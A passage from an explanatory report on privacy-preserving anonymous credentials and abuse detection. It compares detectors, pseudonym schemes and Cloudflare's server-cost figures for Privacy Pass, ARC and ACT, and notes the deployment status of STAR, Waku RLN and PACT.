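Chen and colleagues' detector needs a history for each account, so among the anonymous schemes it works well only with those that give each user one pseudonym per site. Blacklight doesn't use account histories and can work with any of the schemes, but attackers have learned from its rejections how to avoid it. Combining it with a credit balance would let a site deduct many credits for each rejection, but people who upload several photos of the same birthday cake would lose credits too.

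For a photo site, giving each user a pseudonym specific to that site seems the best compromise. The pseudonym could change every month, since a detector that stores queries for 100 hours would lose very little. The site would need a separate list to keep bans in force after a pseudonym changes. The compromise is worse for a chatbot, because a month of someone's prompts can identify them much more easily than a month of holiday pictures.

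### Running costs and deployment

Cloudflare measured how long a server takes to issue and check these credentials, and the table totals its figures for 1,000 requests. The fast single-use tokens replace RSA with a method in which only someone with the issuer's secret key can check a token. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026) describes ARC, a scheme that gives each credential a fixed number of uses.

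| Scheme | Server time for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with blind RSA | 2.73 seconds |
| Privacy Pass with fast tokens | 0.16 seconds |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds |
| ACT | 1.79 seconds |

Cloudflare concludes that single-use tokens still take less server computing time than credentials with many uses. Its own figures support this for the fast tokens but not for blind RSA. None of the schemes would put much load on the photo site. A million uploads a day would take about 12 minutes of computing time with ARC and 30 with ACT. An ACT request also adds about two kilobytes of data, which is tiny compared with a photograph.

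The time each check takes matters more when someone floods a server with fake credentials, because the server has to check each one before refusing it. At Cloudflare's speed, one processor core could check about 1,350 ARC credentials a second. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) reached about 13,900 a second per core by decrypting credentials inside a protected part of the server's processor, where the provider can't read them. Users then have to trust the processor, and the security analysis leaves out physical attacks on it.

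Privacy Pass is the only one of these systems in use on a very large scale. ARC and ACT are still drafts, and Cloudflare warns that current anonymous credentials are vulnerable to quantum computers. The messaging network Waku left the financial penalty out of its first release and disconnects spammers instead, according to its *RLN key benchmarks*. In June 2026, Cloudflare and the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge announced PACT, a successor to Privacy Pass, but gave no date for deploying it, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Porcelli notes that PACT relies on things such as phone numbers and subscriptions, which cost an attacker no more than anyone else.
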